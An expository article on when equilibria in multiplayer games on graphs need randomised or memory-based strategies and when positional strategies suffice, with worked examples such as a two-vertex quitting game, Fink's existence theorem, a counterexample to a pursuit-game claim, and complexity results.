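# When equilibrium in games on graphs requires randomised strategies, and when positional strategies suffice

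## Games on graphs, strategies and equilibria

A game on a graph models a sequence of decisions with no fixed end. The players move a single token along the edges of a directed graph forever, and each has preferences over the infinite path it takes. *Games on Graphs* (Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues, 2023) places the model in automata theory and logic, and in the verification and synthesis of systems. In verification and synthesis, one player represents a system and the other its environment, and a good strategy for the system is a design for its controller. Brice's doctoral thesis, *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2024–2025), gives the example of a hydroelectric dam that has to avoid a flood whatever the weather. When several dams, a grid operator and many consumers share a network, their interests only partly conflict. The aim is then to find an equilibrium, a set of strategies,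 one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

The simplest kind of strategy, a positional strategy, fixes one move per vertex. Some games have an equilibrium in which every player uses such a strategy. In others, the players must randomise, remember part of the past, or do both. What they need depends on the graph, what the players want and the notion of equilibrium used.

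### The arena and the token

An arena is a directed graph in which every vertex belongs to a player, to chance, or to several players at once. Every vertex has at least one outgoing edge, so a token moving along the edges can always continue. The infinite path it follows is called a play.

A simple example has four vertices, a, b, x and y. Player 1 owns a and can move the token to b or x. Player 2 owns b and can move it to a or y. The vertices x and y are terminal, meaning that the only edge out of each leads back to itself, so the token stays there once it arrives. A play from a can be a, x, x, … or a, b, y, y, …. It can also alternate between a and b forever, or do so for a while before reaching x or y. If the token reaches x, each player receives 1. If it reaches y, player 1 receives 3 and player 2 receives 2. If it alternates forever, both receive 0.

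This game is turn-based because at most one player chooses at each vertex, and deterministic because chance owns no vertex. In a stochastic arena, some vertices belong to chance, and a fixed probability distribution picks the next edge there. In a concurrent game, several players choose simultaneously, and their choices determine the next vertex or a distribution over next vertices. *Simple Nash Equilibria for Qualitative Multiplayer Games* (Alluwaym, Main and Schewe, 2026) treats turn-based stochastic arenas as the special case of concurrent ones in which at most one player has more than one option at each vertex. A player in a concurrent game must commit without seeing what the others are choosing, whereas a player in a turn-based game has seen every earlier move before she chooses.

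### Four kinds of strategy

A history is a finite path from the starting vertex to the current one. A player's strategy assigns a probability to each outgoing edge after every history that ends at one of that player's vertices. A strategy profile contains one strategy for each player.

A positional strategy depends only on the current vertex and chooses one outgoing edge with probability 1. Each player in the four-vertex game has two such strategies, so there are four positional profiles, which can all be checked by hand. In general, the number of positional strategies a player has is the product of the numbers of edges leaving each of her vertices, which is finite but grows exponentially.

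A memoryless strategy also depends only on the current vertex, but it may randomise between moves. Player 2 might return to a with probability 3/4 and move to y with probability 1/4 at every visit. Such strategies form a continuum even in a small arena.

A player using a pure finite-memory strategy never randomises. The player has a device with finitely many states, updates its state as the token moves, and chooses the next move based on the current vertex and state. For example, "return to a twice, then move to y" needs three states. A general strategy may depend on the entire history and may mix at every step. Strategies that combine finite memory with mixing lie in between, and Alluwaym and colleagues caution that the several ways of defining them are not equally expressive. Terminology also varies. Some authors write "memoryless" instead of "positional", and in most of Brice's thesis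 a "stationary" strategy is pure.

Memory can do things that mixing cannot, and vice versa. For example, suppose a one-player game starts at either a red vertex or a blue one. Both lead to a vertex v, where the player chooses between a red terminal vertex and a blue one. She wins if the path contains both colours. With one bit of memory, she can always win by remembering the colour of the start and choosing the other. Without memory, she can only choose red at v with some fixed probability p, so she wins with probability 1 − p from the red start and p from the blue start, and no choice of p makes both equal to 1.

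In rock-paper-scissors with ties replayed, optimal play requires randomisation but no memory. Even with unlimited memory, a pure strategy fixes one move after each history, so an opponent who knows the strategy wins in the first round. A player who picks each of the three moves with probability 1/3 in every round wins with probability 1/2 against any opponent.

### Objectives and payoffs

An objective is the set of plays that a player wins. Each of these plays is worth 1 to the player, and every other play is worth 0. In other games, plays can have other numerical values. In the table below, r₀, r₁, r₂, … are the rewards a player collects at each step.

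| Objective or payoff | What the player receives |
|---|---|
| Reachability, target set T | A win if the play visits T at least once |
| Safety, safe set S | A win if the play never leaves S |
| Büchi, good set F | A win if the play visits F infinitely often |
| Co-Büchi, good set F | A win if the play stays in F from some point on |
| Parity, a whole-number priority on each vertex | A win if the largest priority that occurs infinitely often is even |
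| Muller, a list of sets of vertices | A win if the set of vertices visited infinitely often is on the list |
| Discounted sum, discount factor λ between 0 and 1 | r₀ + λr₁ + λ²r₂ + … |
| Mean payoff | The long-run average of the rewards |
| Terminal payoff | The number attached to the terminal vertex that the play reaches; usually 0 if it reaches none |

Several of these objectives are special cases of others. Büchi is parity with priority 2 on the good vertices and 1 on the rest, and co-Büchi is parity with 2 on the good vertices and 3 on the rest. Every parity objective is a Muller objective whose list contains the sets with an even largest priority. Reachability and safety objectives are complements of each other, as are Büchi and co-Büchi objectives, so if one player in a zero-sum game has an objective of one type, the opponent has one of the complementary type. *The Complexity of Nash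 Equilibria in Stochastic Multiplayer Games* (Ummels and Wojtczak, 2011) uses the smallest recurring priority for parity instead of the largest. Renumbering the priorities turns one convention into the other.

A more important difference is whether the outcome depends on how a play begins. Büchi, co-Büchi, parity and Muller objectives are prefix-independent, meaning that adding or deleting a finite stretch at the start does not change whether a play satisfies them. The mean payoff is also prefix-independent, since finitely many rewards do not affect the long-run average. When the running average does not converge, the mean payoff is normally its lower limit. Reachability and safety do depend on the beginning, because a single visit to a target or unsafe state can decide them. The discounted sum does too. With λ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step gives a total of 10, and the first ten steps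 contribute about 6.5 of it.

Chance vertices let win-or-lose games represent many terminal payoffs. For example, a terminal payoff of 0.3 is equivalent in expectation to a chance vertex that leads to a winning terminal vertex with probability 0.3 and to a losing one otherwise. Ummels and Wojtczak use this equivalence to write arbitrary rational probabilities as payoffs in games where every player either wins or loses. Because it requires chance vertices, this replacement cannot extend a result about deterministic win-or-lose games to games with terminal payoffs.

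When chance or mixing is present, a player's payoff is an expectation. For an objective this is just the probability of winning.

### Value and equilibrium

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. The value from a vertex is the payoff that the first player can guarantee, or approach as closely as she likes, against every strategy of the second. For the game to have a value, the second player must also be able to hold her to that payoff. A theorem of Martin and of Maitra and Sudderth, which Ummels and Wojtczak quote, establishes that turn-based stochastic games with any objective in the table have a value, and that both players can come within any ε > 0 of it using pure strategies. The result on pure strategies fails when players move simultaneously. In rock-paper-scissors, a pure strategy guarantees a winning probability of 0, while the value is 1/2.

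An optimal strategy guarantees the value exactly. One may not exist, because a player may be able to approach the value without attaining it.

With more players, or interests that partly agree, Nash equilibrium takes over. Write u(i, σ, v) for player i's expected payoff when play starts at v and everyone follows the profile σ. The profile is a Nash equilibrium from v if, for every player i and every other strategy τ that i could adopt while the rest keep theirs,

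u(i, σ with τ in place of i's strategy, v) ≤ u(i, σ, v).

If we add ε to the right-hand side, the profile is an ε-equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone. This weaker notion matters for concurrent reachability games because some of them have no exact equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, a profile is a Nash equilibrium exactly when both strategies are optimal, so every equilibrium gives the same payoffs.

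Whether a strategy profile is a Nash equilibrium can depend on the starting vertex. In the four-vertex game, let player 1 move from a to x and let player 2 return from b to a. From a, this is a Nash equilibrium with payoff 1 to each player. Player 1 gains nothing by moving to b, however often she tries, because player 2 sends the token back to a. Player 2 cannot improve his payoff because he never gets to move. The same profile is not an equilibrium from b, because player 2 receives 1 by returning to a, where player 1 moves to x, but would receive 2 by moving to y.

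An everywhere equilibrium is a single strategy profile that is a Nash equilibrium from every vertex. Here, moving from a to b and from b to y is such a profile, with payoffs 3 and 2.

Here one positional profile is an equilibrium from every start. No positional profile is in the red-and-blue game, even though that game has a single player, whose equilibria are just her optimal strategies. She has a positional strategy that is optimal from the red start, which chooses blue at v, and another that is optimal from the blue start, which chooses red at v. Proving that each start has a positional equilibrium therefore does not prove that a positional everywhere equilibrium exists. A later example, a circle of six players with reachability and safety objectives, also has no positional everywhere equilibrium.

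A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a profile that remains a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including histories that would not occur if every player followed it. This excludes threats that a player would not want to carry out. Brice gives the example of two people who sign a document in turn and earn money only if both sign. If both plan never to sign, neither gains by changing alone, so the plans form a Nash equilibrium. But once the first person has signed, the second would do better to sign as well. In the four-vertex game, Player 2's return from b to a is the same kind of threat.

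Everywhere and subgame-perfect equilibria are closely related, but neither implies the other. Suppose player 1 always goes to x, while player 2 returns to a if the play began at a and moves to y if it began at b. No player can gain by deviating from this profile, whichever vertex the play starts at, so it is an everywhere equilibrium. But after the history a, b, player 2 still returns to a for a payoff of 1, although moving to y would give him 2, so the profile is not subgame-perfect from a. Conversely, a subgame-perfect equilibrium can fail to be an everywhere equilibrium even with only one active player. Suppose she has a target t, an edge from t to a vertex v, and a choice at v between t and a dead end. Always choosing the dead end is subgame-perfect from t, because she has already won before her first move, but it is not an equilibrium from v, where she could win by moving to t. Alluwaym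 and colleagues draw a two-player reachability game with a profile that is likewise subgame-perfect but not an everywhere equilibrium.

In all the games of the table, a memoryless everywhere equilibrium is also subgame-perfect from every start. This is because, after a history that ends at v, all players continue as if the play had begun at v. The history either leaves the objective unchanged, has already settled a reachability or safety objective, or adds a constant to a discounted sum and rescales the rest.

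### Checking whether a player can gain by deviating

A player has infinitely many possible deviations, but equilibria can be checked because each deviation involves only one player. If all the other players use fixed memoryless strategies, each of their vertices behaves like a chance vertex with known probabilities on its edges. At a concurrent vertex, averaging over the others' mixed choices gives a distribution over next vertices for each option of the remaining player. She therefore faces a Markov decision process, a model with one decision-maker and chance, which Ummels and Wojtczak credit to Bellman. A memoryless profile is a Nash equilibrium from v exactly when every player receives the best payoff attainable from v in her own Markov decision process.

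Bertrand and colleagues prove that in finite Markov decision processes a single positional strategy, computable in polynomial time, is optimal from every vertex for discounted sums, reachability, Büchi, parity and mean payoff. Safety follows from the parity case because, if every unsafe vertex is made terminal, never leaving the safe set is equivalent to staying in it from some point on, which is a co-Büchi objective. For all these objectives, a player who can gain by any deviation, however much memory and randomisation it uses, can also gain by a positional one.

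In the four-vertex game, it is an equilibrium from both a and b for player 1 always to move from a to b and for player 2 to move from b back to a with probability 3/4 and to y with probability 1/4. Each visit to b ends the circling with probability 1/4, so the token reaches y with probability 1 and the players receive 3 and 2. With player 2's strategy fixed, b acts as a chance vertex. Player 1's positional choices from a are then x, worth 1 to her, and b, worth 3. Any other strategy gives her a weighted average of 3, 1 and 0, so she cannot get more than 3. With player 1's strategy fixed, a has a single exit to b, and player 2 already receives 2, the most he can obtain.

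Discounting changes the verdict. Let the payoffs arrive once, on the move into x or y, and let λ = 0.9. From b player 2 can have 2 at once. Under his mixed strategy he receives some amount w instead. With probability 1/4 he is paid 2, and with probability 3/4 he is back at b two steps later, which gives

w = ¼ · 2 + ¾ · 0.9² · w,

so w is about 1.27 and he should stop mixing. Player 1's best reply to that mixing depends on her patience. If she always moves to b, her payoff z from a satisfies

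z = λ · (¼ · 3 + ¾ · λ · z).

This gives about 1.72 for λ = 0.9, which is more than the 1 she gets at x. For λ = 0.7 it gives about 0.83, so she should take x. In both cases one of her two positional strategies is a best reply.

For discounted sums, optimality can be checked one vertex at a time. The optimal values are the only solution to the one-step equations, which set the value of each vertex to the largest available sum of the immediate reward and the discounted expected value of the next vertex. Any strategy that picks a maximising move at every vertex is optimal. These equations reappear in the games where a memoryless equilibrium always exists but may require randomisation. The local check fails for reachability and terminal payoffs. In the undiscounted game, if player 1 always moves to b, player 2 can still obtain 2 after returning to a, just as he can by moving to y. But if he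 returns every time, play cycles forever and he receives nothing. Checking his strategy therefore requires computing its overall payoff and comparing it with the optimum.

Under general Muller objectives, checking only positional deviations is not enough to establish an equilibrium. Suppose a single player controls a centre vertex c with edges to p and q, both of which lead back to c, and wins if the play visits all three vertices infinitely often. (*Games on Graphs* gives the same example with one vertex, two loops and colours on the edges.) A positional strategy always chooses the same successor of c, so it loses. Alternating between p and q wins with two memory states, and tossing a fair coin at c wins with probability 1 and no memory. Since "always p" and "always q" both give payoff 0, someone who checked only positional deviations would wrongly conclude that "always p" is an equilibrium.

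Chatterjee, De Alfaro and Henzinger (2004), in *Trading memory for randomness*, proved that Markov decision processes, in which a player faces only chance, have memoryless optimal strategies for every Muller objective, provided that the player may randomise. Their proof uses end components. An end component is a set of vertices within which the player can keep the token forever, whatever chance does, and can travel from any vertex to any other. Under any strategy, the vertices visited infinitely often form an end component with probability 1. Conversely, a player who chooses uniformly among the moves that stay inside an end component visits all of its vertices infinitely often. So she maximises the probability of reaching an end component whose vertex set is on her winning list, and randomises in this way once she is there. If winning end components overlap, she can choose a maximal collection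 of disjoint ones, since any other winning end component intersects a member of the collection and she can reach that member from it with probability 1. Ummels and Wojtczak note that linear programming computes the greatest probability of reaching a winning end component. This is the value to compare with her payoff in the profile.

The reduction still works when the other players use finite memory. Each vertex of the Markov decision process is then a pair consisting of a memory state and a vertex of the arena, and the process is still finite. A positional reply in this larger process may depend on the others' memory state, so the deviating player may need memory in the original arena too. If the others use unbounded memory, the process becomes infinite and a positional best reply is no longer guaranteed. *Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2017) shows that with countably many vertices,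 an optimal strategy for a parity objective may not even exist. Ummels and Wojtczak prove that checking pure deviations is still enough in every turn-based game with win-or-lose objectives, because if some deviation is profitable, then so is one that never randomises, though it may have to use the whole history.

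## Checking a candidate equilibrium in a two-state game where both players must mix

Because optimality under discounting can be checked one vertex at a time, the following two-vertex game is easy to solve completely by hand.

Player 1 owns vertex 1 and player 2 owns vertex 2. The owner of the current vertex either quits, which ends the game, or continues, which passes the token to the other vertex. If player 1 quits, the payoffs are (1, −4), with player 1's payoff listed first. If player 2 quits, they are (4, −1). Each pass of the token halves all later payoffs, and if nobody ever quits, both players receive 0. Player 1 does best when player 2 quits. Player 2 does best when nobody quits, but if he expects player 1 to quit on the next move, he prefers to quit now and receive −1, because continuing would give him half of −4, or −2.

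### The four positional profiles

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Payoffs from 1 | Payoffs from 2 | A profitable deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| quits | quits | (1, −4) | (4, −1) | From 1, player 1 continues and gets ½ · 4 = 2 instead of 1 |
| continues | quits | (2, −½) | (4, −1) | From 2, player 2 continues and gets 0 instead of −1 |
| continues | continues | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | From 1, player 1 quits and gets 1 instead of 0 |
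| quits | continues | (1, −4) | (½, −2) | From 2, player 2 quits and gets −1 instead of −2 |

Each deviation produces the profile in the next row, and the last one leads back to the first row. So the game has no positional everywhere equilibrium.

The game does have a positional equilibrium for each starting vertex taken separately. From vertex 1, it is an equilibrium for player 1 to quit and player 2 to plan to continue. Player 1 gets 1 immediately. If she passed the token, it would come straight back, and quitting then would be worth only ¼. Player 2 never moves, so he cannot gain by changing his plan. From vertex 2, it is an equilibrium for both players to plan to quit. Player 2 then loses 1, and he would lose 2 by continuing.

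These two equilibria differ in what player 2 does at vertex 2, and neither remains an equilibrium when a fair coin chooses the starting vertex. If player 1 quits and player 2 continues, player 2 expects ½ · (−4) + ½ · (−2) = −3, but he can raise this to ½ · (−4) + ½ · (−1) = −2.5 by quitting at vertex 2. If both quit, player 1 expects ½ · 1 + ½ · 4 = 2.5, but she can raise this to 3 by continuing at vertex 1. The other two profiles are not equilibria from either vertex. The game therefore has no positional equilibrium even for this one fixed starting distribution.

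Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman published a game of this kind in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (2005). In their version, the owner of a vertex either keeps the token and collects a reward or sends it to the other player, and the discount factor is ¾. They found it surprising that such games need randomness, because nobody has to guess what another player is choosing, as they would in rock-paper-scissors.

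### Solving for the mixture

Let player 1 quit with probability p at every visit to vertex 1, and let player 2 quit with probability q at every visit to vertex 2. Player 1 is willing to mix only if both of her moves are worth the same. Quitting is worth 1. If she continues once and quits at her next turn, she gets

½ · (4q + (1 − q) · ½ · 1) = ¼ + 7q/4,

which equals 1 when q = 3/7. Player 2 gets −1 by quitting. If he continues once and then quits, he gets

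½ · (−4p + (1 − p) · ½ · (−1)) = −¼ − 7p/4,

which equals −1 when p = 3/7.

So each player quits with probability 3/7, and the values are (1, −2) at vertex 1 and (2, −1) at vertex 2. The values for the player who is not moving check out, since player 1 receives 3/7 · 4 + 4/7 · ½ = 2 at vertex 2 and player 2 receives 3/7 · (−4) + 4/7 · (−½) = −2 at vertex 1. Continuing is then worth ½ · 2 = 1 to player 1 at vertex 1 and ½ · (−2) = −1 to player 2 at vertex 2, the same as quitting.

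No other memoryless profile is an everywhere equilibrium. If q were above 3/7, player 1 would always continue, and player 2's best response would be never to quit, so q would be 0. If q were below 3/7, player 1 would always quit, and player 2 would then always quit too, so q would be 1. So q must be 3/7, and player 2 mixes only if p = 3/7. The game of Zinkevich and colleagues also has a single memoryless equilibrium, in which player 1 sends the token with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12.

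### Why the mixture cannot simply be made pure

Against player 2's mixture, player 1 gets 1 from vertex 1 whatever she does, and player 2's two moves are also tied. Equilibrium still requires both players to mix, so player 1 can't always quit and player 2 can't settle on one of his tied moves.

Player 1 gets the same payoff whether she quits or continues, but player 2 does not. His value of −2 at vertex 1 is a weighted average of −4, when she quits, and −½, when she continues. If she always quits, continuing is worth −2 to him, so he quits every time, and then she would rather continue. If she always continues, he can avoid any loss by continuing too, and then she would rather quit. Each player's probability of quitting keeps the other indifferent.

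Suppose player 2 also receives ½ every time he continues, and nothing else changes. Player 1's payoffs are the same, but she must now quit with probability 5/7 instead of 3/7 to keep him indifferent. A Q value is a player's payoff when the mover makes a given move and everyone follows the equilibrium afterwards. The new equilibrium has the same Q values as the old one. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that for every game in their class, there is another with different rewards and a different equilibrium but identical Q values. A learning algorithm that computes Q values and derives each player's strategy from them alone therefore fails to find the equilibrium in some of these games.

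This problem does not arise in a zero-sum game, because player 2's payoff is the negative of player 1's, so a tie for one is a tie for the other. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria in Discounted Perfect Information Stochastic Games* (Hansen and Nie, 2025) credits Shapley with observing that discounted zero-sum games in which one player moves at a time have optimal positional strategies. Ties are also harmless when the arena has no cycles, even if the game is not zero-sum, because one can work backwards from the end and break each tie arbitrarily, with all later choices already fixed. This does not work in the quitting game, where player 1's best choice at vertex 1 depends on player 2's choice at vertex 2, which in turn depends on player 1's choice at vertex 1.

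### The theorem of Fink and Takahashi

Every finite discounted game has a memoryless equilibrium, even with chance, simultaneous moves and any number of players. Fink (1964), in *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game*, proved this for finitely many states and moves, and allowed each player a separate discount factor. Takahashi (1964), in *Equilibrium Points of Stochastic Non-Cooperative n-Person Games*, proved a companion theorem for infinite but compact sets of moves and continuous payoffs. Instead of discounting, he assumed that the game stops at every step with at least some fixed positive probability. Discounting and random stopping are closely related, since halving the weight of later payoffs at each move has the same effect on expected payoffs as stopping the game with probability ½ after each move.

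The first part of Fink's two-part proof finds the payoff each player can get from each vertex by playing a best reply to a fixed memoryless profile x. It starts with a guess v of these payoffs. To update v, each player chooses the best mixture of moves for one step, given that the others follow x, and collects the discounted v afterwards. If two guesses differ by at most d, their updates differ by at most λd, where λ < 1 is the largest of the players' discount factors. Repeated updates therefore converge to the same limit from any starting guess, and this limit gives the best-reply payoffs.

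Second, let φ(x) be the set of all profiles in which every player uses only moves that attain these best payoffs against x. This set is never empty, and it is convex because a mixture of optimal moves is optimal. The map φ also has a closed graph, meaning that if profiles xₖ converge to x, and best replies yₖ to them converge to y, then y is a best reply to x. By Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, some profile x belongs to φ(x), so each player's strategy in x is a best reply. Because the replies are optimal at every vertex, x is an everywhere equilibrium.

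In the quitting game, the memoryless profiles are the points (p, q) of a unit square. Player 1's best reply is to quit when q < 3/7 and to continue when q > 3/7. Player 2's best reply is to continue when p < 3/7 and to quit when p > 3/7. Any mixture is a best reply for player 1 when q = 3/7, and for player 2 when p = 3/7. The two best-reply curves cross only at (3/7, 3/7). The positional profiles are the four corners of the square. Kakutani's theorem does not apply to them because they do not form a convex set, and best replies cycle through them.

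The theorem can fail when there are infinitely many states. *Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium* (Levy, 2013) gives a discounted game with a continuum of states and no memoryless equilibrium, even though the game has finitely many players and moves, no chance and no simultaneous choices. The theorem can also fail without discounting. Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze (1997) found a three-player game in which only cyclic strategies form an equilibrium, and memoryless strategies do not even give an ε-equilibrium for small ε.

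### Pursuit games on graphs

In *Generalized Cops and Robbers*, Kehagias (2018) argued that a large family of discounted turn-based games has positional everywhere equilibria. In these games, players take turns moving tokens along the edges of an undirected graph or leaving them in place, and the game ends when one player captures another. A state records the position of every token and whose turn it is, and every player receives a bounded payoff in each state.

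Kehagias's proof starts from Fink's memoryless equilibrium. In each state only one player has a choice, and some single move gives that player as much as the mixture does. Kehagias picks such a move, breaking ties arbitrarily, and concludes that all the players' values stay the same. That conclusion holds for the player who moves but not for the others, as the quitting game shows.

The quitting game is a member of this family. Two players stand at opposite ends of a single edge, player 1 at a and player 2 at b, with a discount factor of ½. The capture state pays (¼, −1) if player 1 steps onto b, and (1, −¼) if player 2 steps onto a. All other states pay 0. Player 2 is like a fugitive who loses less by surrendering than by being caught, and player 1 is like a pursuer who earns more from a surrender. Each capture pays one turn after the move that causes it, so the two captures are worth (1/8,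 −½) and (½, −1/8) when the players choose. These are the quitting payoffs divided by 8, and staying in place passes the turn at a discount of ½, so this pursuit game has no positional everywhere equilibrium. Kehagias requires only that payoffs be bounded, and explicitly allows any values between −1 and 1, so his theorem is false as stated.

Some of the games Kehagias had in mind avoid the problem for other reasons. The two-player game, in which one player chases the other for payoffs of 1 and −1, is zero-sum. In the three-player game, player 1 chases player 2, who chases player 3, and each capture gives 1 to the captor and −1 to the captive. For this game, a later theorem in the same paper gives a sound argument. If players 1 and 3 are treated as a team against player 2, the game is zero-sum, so both sides have optimal positional strategies. Player 1 never receives less than 0, player 3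 never receives more than 0, and at most one capture happens. If player 1 or player 3 could gain by deviating, the team's total would therefore rise too, contradicting its optimality. Kehagias states the result for graphs on which a single pursuer can always catch a single evader, but his proof does not use this condition.

He also shows by example that the team argument fails with four players. In games with four or more players and payoffs of 1 and −1, neither proof settles whether a positional equilibrium always exists.

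The same question arises for a game in which rival cops chase a robber and the cop who catches him earns more than the others. Konstantinidis and Kehagias (2017), in *Selfish Cops and Active Robber*, state that this game always has a positional equilibrium, and Kehagias later lists it among the games his theorem covers. The 2017 paper justifies deterministic strategies by perfect information, since one player moves at a time and knows all the earlier moves. But the quitting game also has perfect information, so perfect information alone cannot justify strategies that are both deterministic and positional.

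The existence of pure equilibria that use memory is better established in these games. Kehagias separately constructs one in which the players switch strategy to punish anyone who deviates. Konstantinidis and Kehagias (2019), in *On positionality of trigger strategies Nash Equilibria in SCAR*, asked when such equilibria are positional in the game of rival cops. They found that none are positional if the graph has at least three vertices and a cop who misses the capture still gets a share of the reward. This leaves open whether the game has a positional equilibrium of some other type.

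### A pure equilibrium with a clock

In the quitting game, too, the players can use memory instead of mixing. They follow a clock that repeats every four steps. The table gives the payoffs from each step onward.

| Step | Move | Payoffs from this step | Mover's payoff from deviating once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 quits | (1, −4) | ½ · 1 = ½, instead of 1 |
| 2 | Player 2 continues | (1, −¼) | −1, instead of −¼ |
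| 3 | Player 1 continues | (2, −½) | 1, instead of 2 |
| 4 | Player 2 quits | (4, −1) | ½ · (−4) = −2, instead of −1 |

At every step the mover strictly prefers to follow the clock. With discounting, checking single deviations is enough, so the profile is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in pure strategies. The clock can start at step 1 or step 3 if play starts at vertex 1, and at step 2 or step 4 if play starts at vertex 2. The players need only one bit of memory, because the current vertex shows whether the step is odd or even. They flip the bit whenever the token returns from vertex 2 to vertex 1.

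The clock can also give both players higher payoffs than the mixed equilibrium. From vertex 1 at step 3, the payoffs are (2, −½) with the clock and (1, −2) in the mixed equilibrium.

A simpler use of memory gives a weaker equilibrium, in which player 1 always quits, while player 2 continues if play began at vertex 1 and quits if it began at vertex 2. This profile combines the two earlier positional equilibria, and it remains an equilibrium when a coin toss chooses the starting vertex. Like the similar profile in the four-vertex game, it is an everywhere equilibrium but not subgame-perfect.

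Zinkevich and colleagues call clock strategies cyclic equilibria, in which the players cycle through a fixed list of memoryless profiles regardless of what has happened so far. They find these equilibria by value iteration, which starts with a value of 0 at every vertex and repeatedly works out the best move when one more step remains. In the quitting game, the best moves for players 1 and 2 are (quit, continue), (quit, quit), (continue, quit) and (continue, continue), in that order. The list then repeats, so value iteration never settles on one profile. The clock plays this list in reverse order, because it counts the steps that have passed, while value iteration counts the steps that remain.

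Zinkevich and colleagues proved that this procedure finds a cyclic equilibrium after finitely many steps in every two-player, two-vertex game of their class. They also generated random turn-based games without chance, a thousand for each combination of two to five vertices and two to ten moves. Value iteration reached a cycle of length 100 or less in 99.99 per cent of the games, and at most 5 per cent of the games had no positional everywhere equilibrium. They did not determine how long the cycles can get in general.

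### How hard it is to compute a memoryless equilibrium

Finding the right mixture in a large arena is much harder than checking it. Fink's proof shows that an equilibrium exists, but it relies on Kakutani's theorem, which gives no efficient way to find one. The complexity class PPAD contains search problems for which arguments of this kind guarantee a solution. Computing a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game given by a payoff table is one of the hardest problems in PPAD, and no polynomial-time algorithm is known.

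Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford (2022), in *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved that computing an approximate memoryless equilibrium of a discounted game is in PPAD and is as hard as any problem in that class, even when the game is turn-based. They also showed that turn-based games can be solved in polynomial time under extra conditions on the rewards. Their hardness proof needed many players. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, proved hardness for two players with a discount factor of ½. Their result holds for some constant ε > 0 when the ε-equilibrium must hold from every vertex. Without this requirement, they proved hardness only for an ε that shrinks as the number of vertices grows, or for constant ε if a conjecture holds.

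Hansen and Nie gave an explicit constant: with payoffs between 0 and 1, they proved hardness for every ε below (3 − 2√2)/288, about 0.0006, even if the two players strictly alternate and never have more than two moves. Their proof turns a logical circuit into a game. Each node of the circuit becomes a vertex, and the probability that the vertex's owner plays the move "1" encodes whether the node is 0, 1 or undetermined. For a NOT gate, the owner of the output vertex chooses between a fixed reward and moving to the input vertex, where she earns more if her opponent is more likely to play "1". A high probability of "1" at the input therefore makes a low probability of "1" optimal at the output, and vice versa.

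They also proved that finding an exact memoryless equilibrium of a two-player game is in PPAD, so the problem is PPAD-complete. The main idea is to search for the players' values first and then solve for the mixture. In the quitting game, once player 1 is indifferent at vertex 1, her choice can give player 2 any value there between −4 and −½. Equilibrium requires this value to be −2, and solving a linear equation gives p = 3/7. The same method works in every two-player game because the mixture at each vertex has to match only one other player's value. It also follows that a two-player game described entirely by rational numbers has a memoryless equilibrium with only rational probabilities.

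With three players, one player's mixture at a vertex must give the right values to two others at once, and the equilibrium probabilities can be irrational. Hansen and Nie constructed a three-player variant of the quitting game. A token goes around a ring of three vertices, and each vertex's owner either quits for a reward of 1 or passes the token on. The payoffs to the other two players depend on a whole number a, and the probabilities in the only memoryless equilibrium involve √a. For a = 2, each player passes with an irrational probability of about 0.92.

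They added a fourth player who chooses between a fixed reward and a random selection of such rings, which let them show that computing an exact equilibrium is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots is at most a given integer. That comparison is difficult because the sum can be extremely close to the integer. Computing an exact equilibrium of a payoff-table game with three or more players is complete for FIXP, a larger class than PPAD. Hansen and Nie leave open whether the problem is equally hard for turn-based discounted games with three or more players.

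## Testing whether one player can do without memory against an opponent

Ties force both players to randomise in the quitting game, but they do not cause this problem in turn-based zero-sum games. For many payoffs, both players of such a game have optimal positional strategies. Zero-sum games also matter when there are more players, because many multiplayer equilibria rely on threats that are strategies for a zero-sum game between one player and all the others.

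Player 1 wants a high payoff and player 2 wants a low one. Each edge carries a colour, such as a reward or a priority, and the payoff depends only on the sequence of colours along the play. A payoff is positionally determined on a class of arenas if each player has, on every arena in the class, a positional strategy that is optimal from every vertex. These two strategies form a positional everywhere equilibrium.

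### Discounted payoffs, mean payoffs and parity

Suppose player 1 owns vertex a, where she can stay for a reward of 1 or move to b for a reward of 6. Player 2 owns b, where he can stay for a reward of 0 or return to a for a reward of 2.

With discounting, the one-step equations now take the largest available sum at player 1's vertices and the smallest at player 2's. They still have exactly one solution, for the same reason that the updates in Fink's proof converge. If player 1 always takes an edge that attains the maximum, player 2 cannot push her payoff below the value. Player 2 can likewise keep her payoff from exceeding the value by always taking an edge that attains the minimum. In the example, player 2 always stays at b, so b is worth 0. Staying at a forever is worth 1/(1 − λ) and moving is worth 6, so player 1 should move if λ is below 5/6 and stay if it is above.

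Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski proved in 1979 that mean-payoff games on finite arenas are positionally determined. Dorfman and Zwick (2026) call this theorem "intuitive, but non-trivial" in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them*. The proof compares the infinite game with a finite one that stops as soon as the token returns to a vertex it has already visited. The payoff of the finite game is the average reward on the cycle formed by that return, and backward induction shows that this finite game has a value.

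A player can turn an optimal strategy for the finite game into one for the infinite game by keeping a list of the vertices on the current path. Whenever a cycle closes, she deletes it from the list and continues as if the token had never gone round it. If the finite game has value v, every cycle player 1 deletes has an average of at least v. In an arena with n vertices, fewer than n moves lie outside the deleted cycles at any point, so the long-run average is also at least v. Player 2 can keep the average at most v in the same way, so the two games have the same value.

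This strategy still uses memory, because the player has to keep the list. To remove the need for memory, take one of player 1's vertices, w, and change the finite game so that the players forget everything before the first visit to w. The value stays the same, because finitely many rewards do not affect a long-run average. In the new game player 1 moves from w at most once, since a second visit ends the game, and what follows does not depend on how the token reached w. She therefore has one best edge there. In the infinite game w now stays first on her list, so she takes this edge at every visit. Deleting her other edges at w does not lower the value of any vertex, and repeating the step at each of her vertices leaves a positional strategy that is optimal everywhere. The same argument works for player 2.

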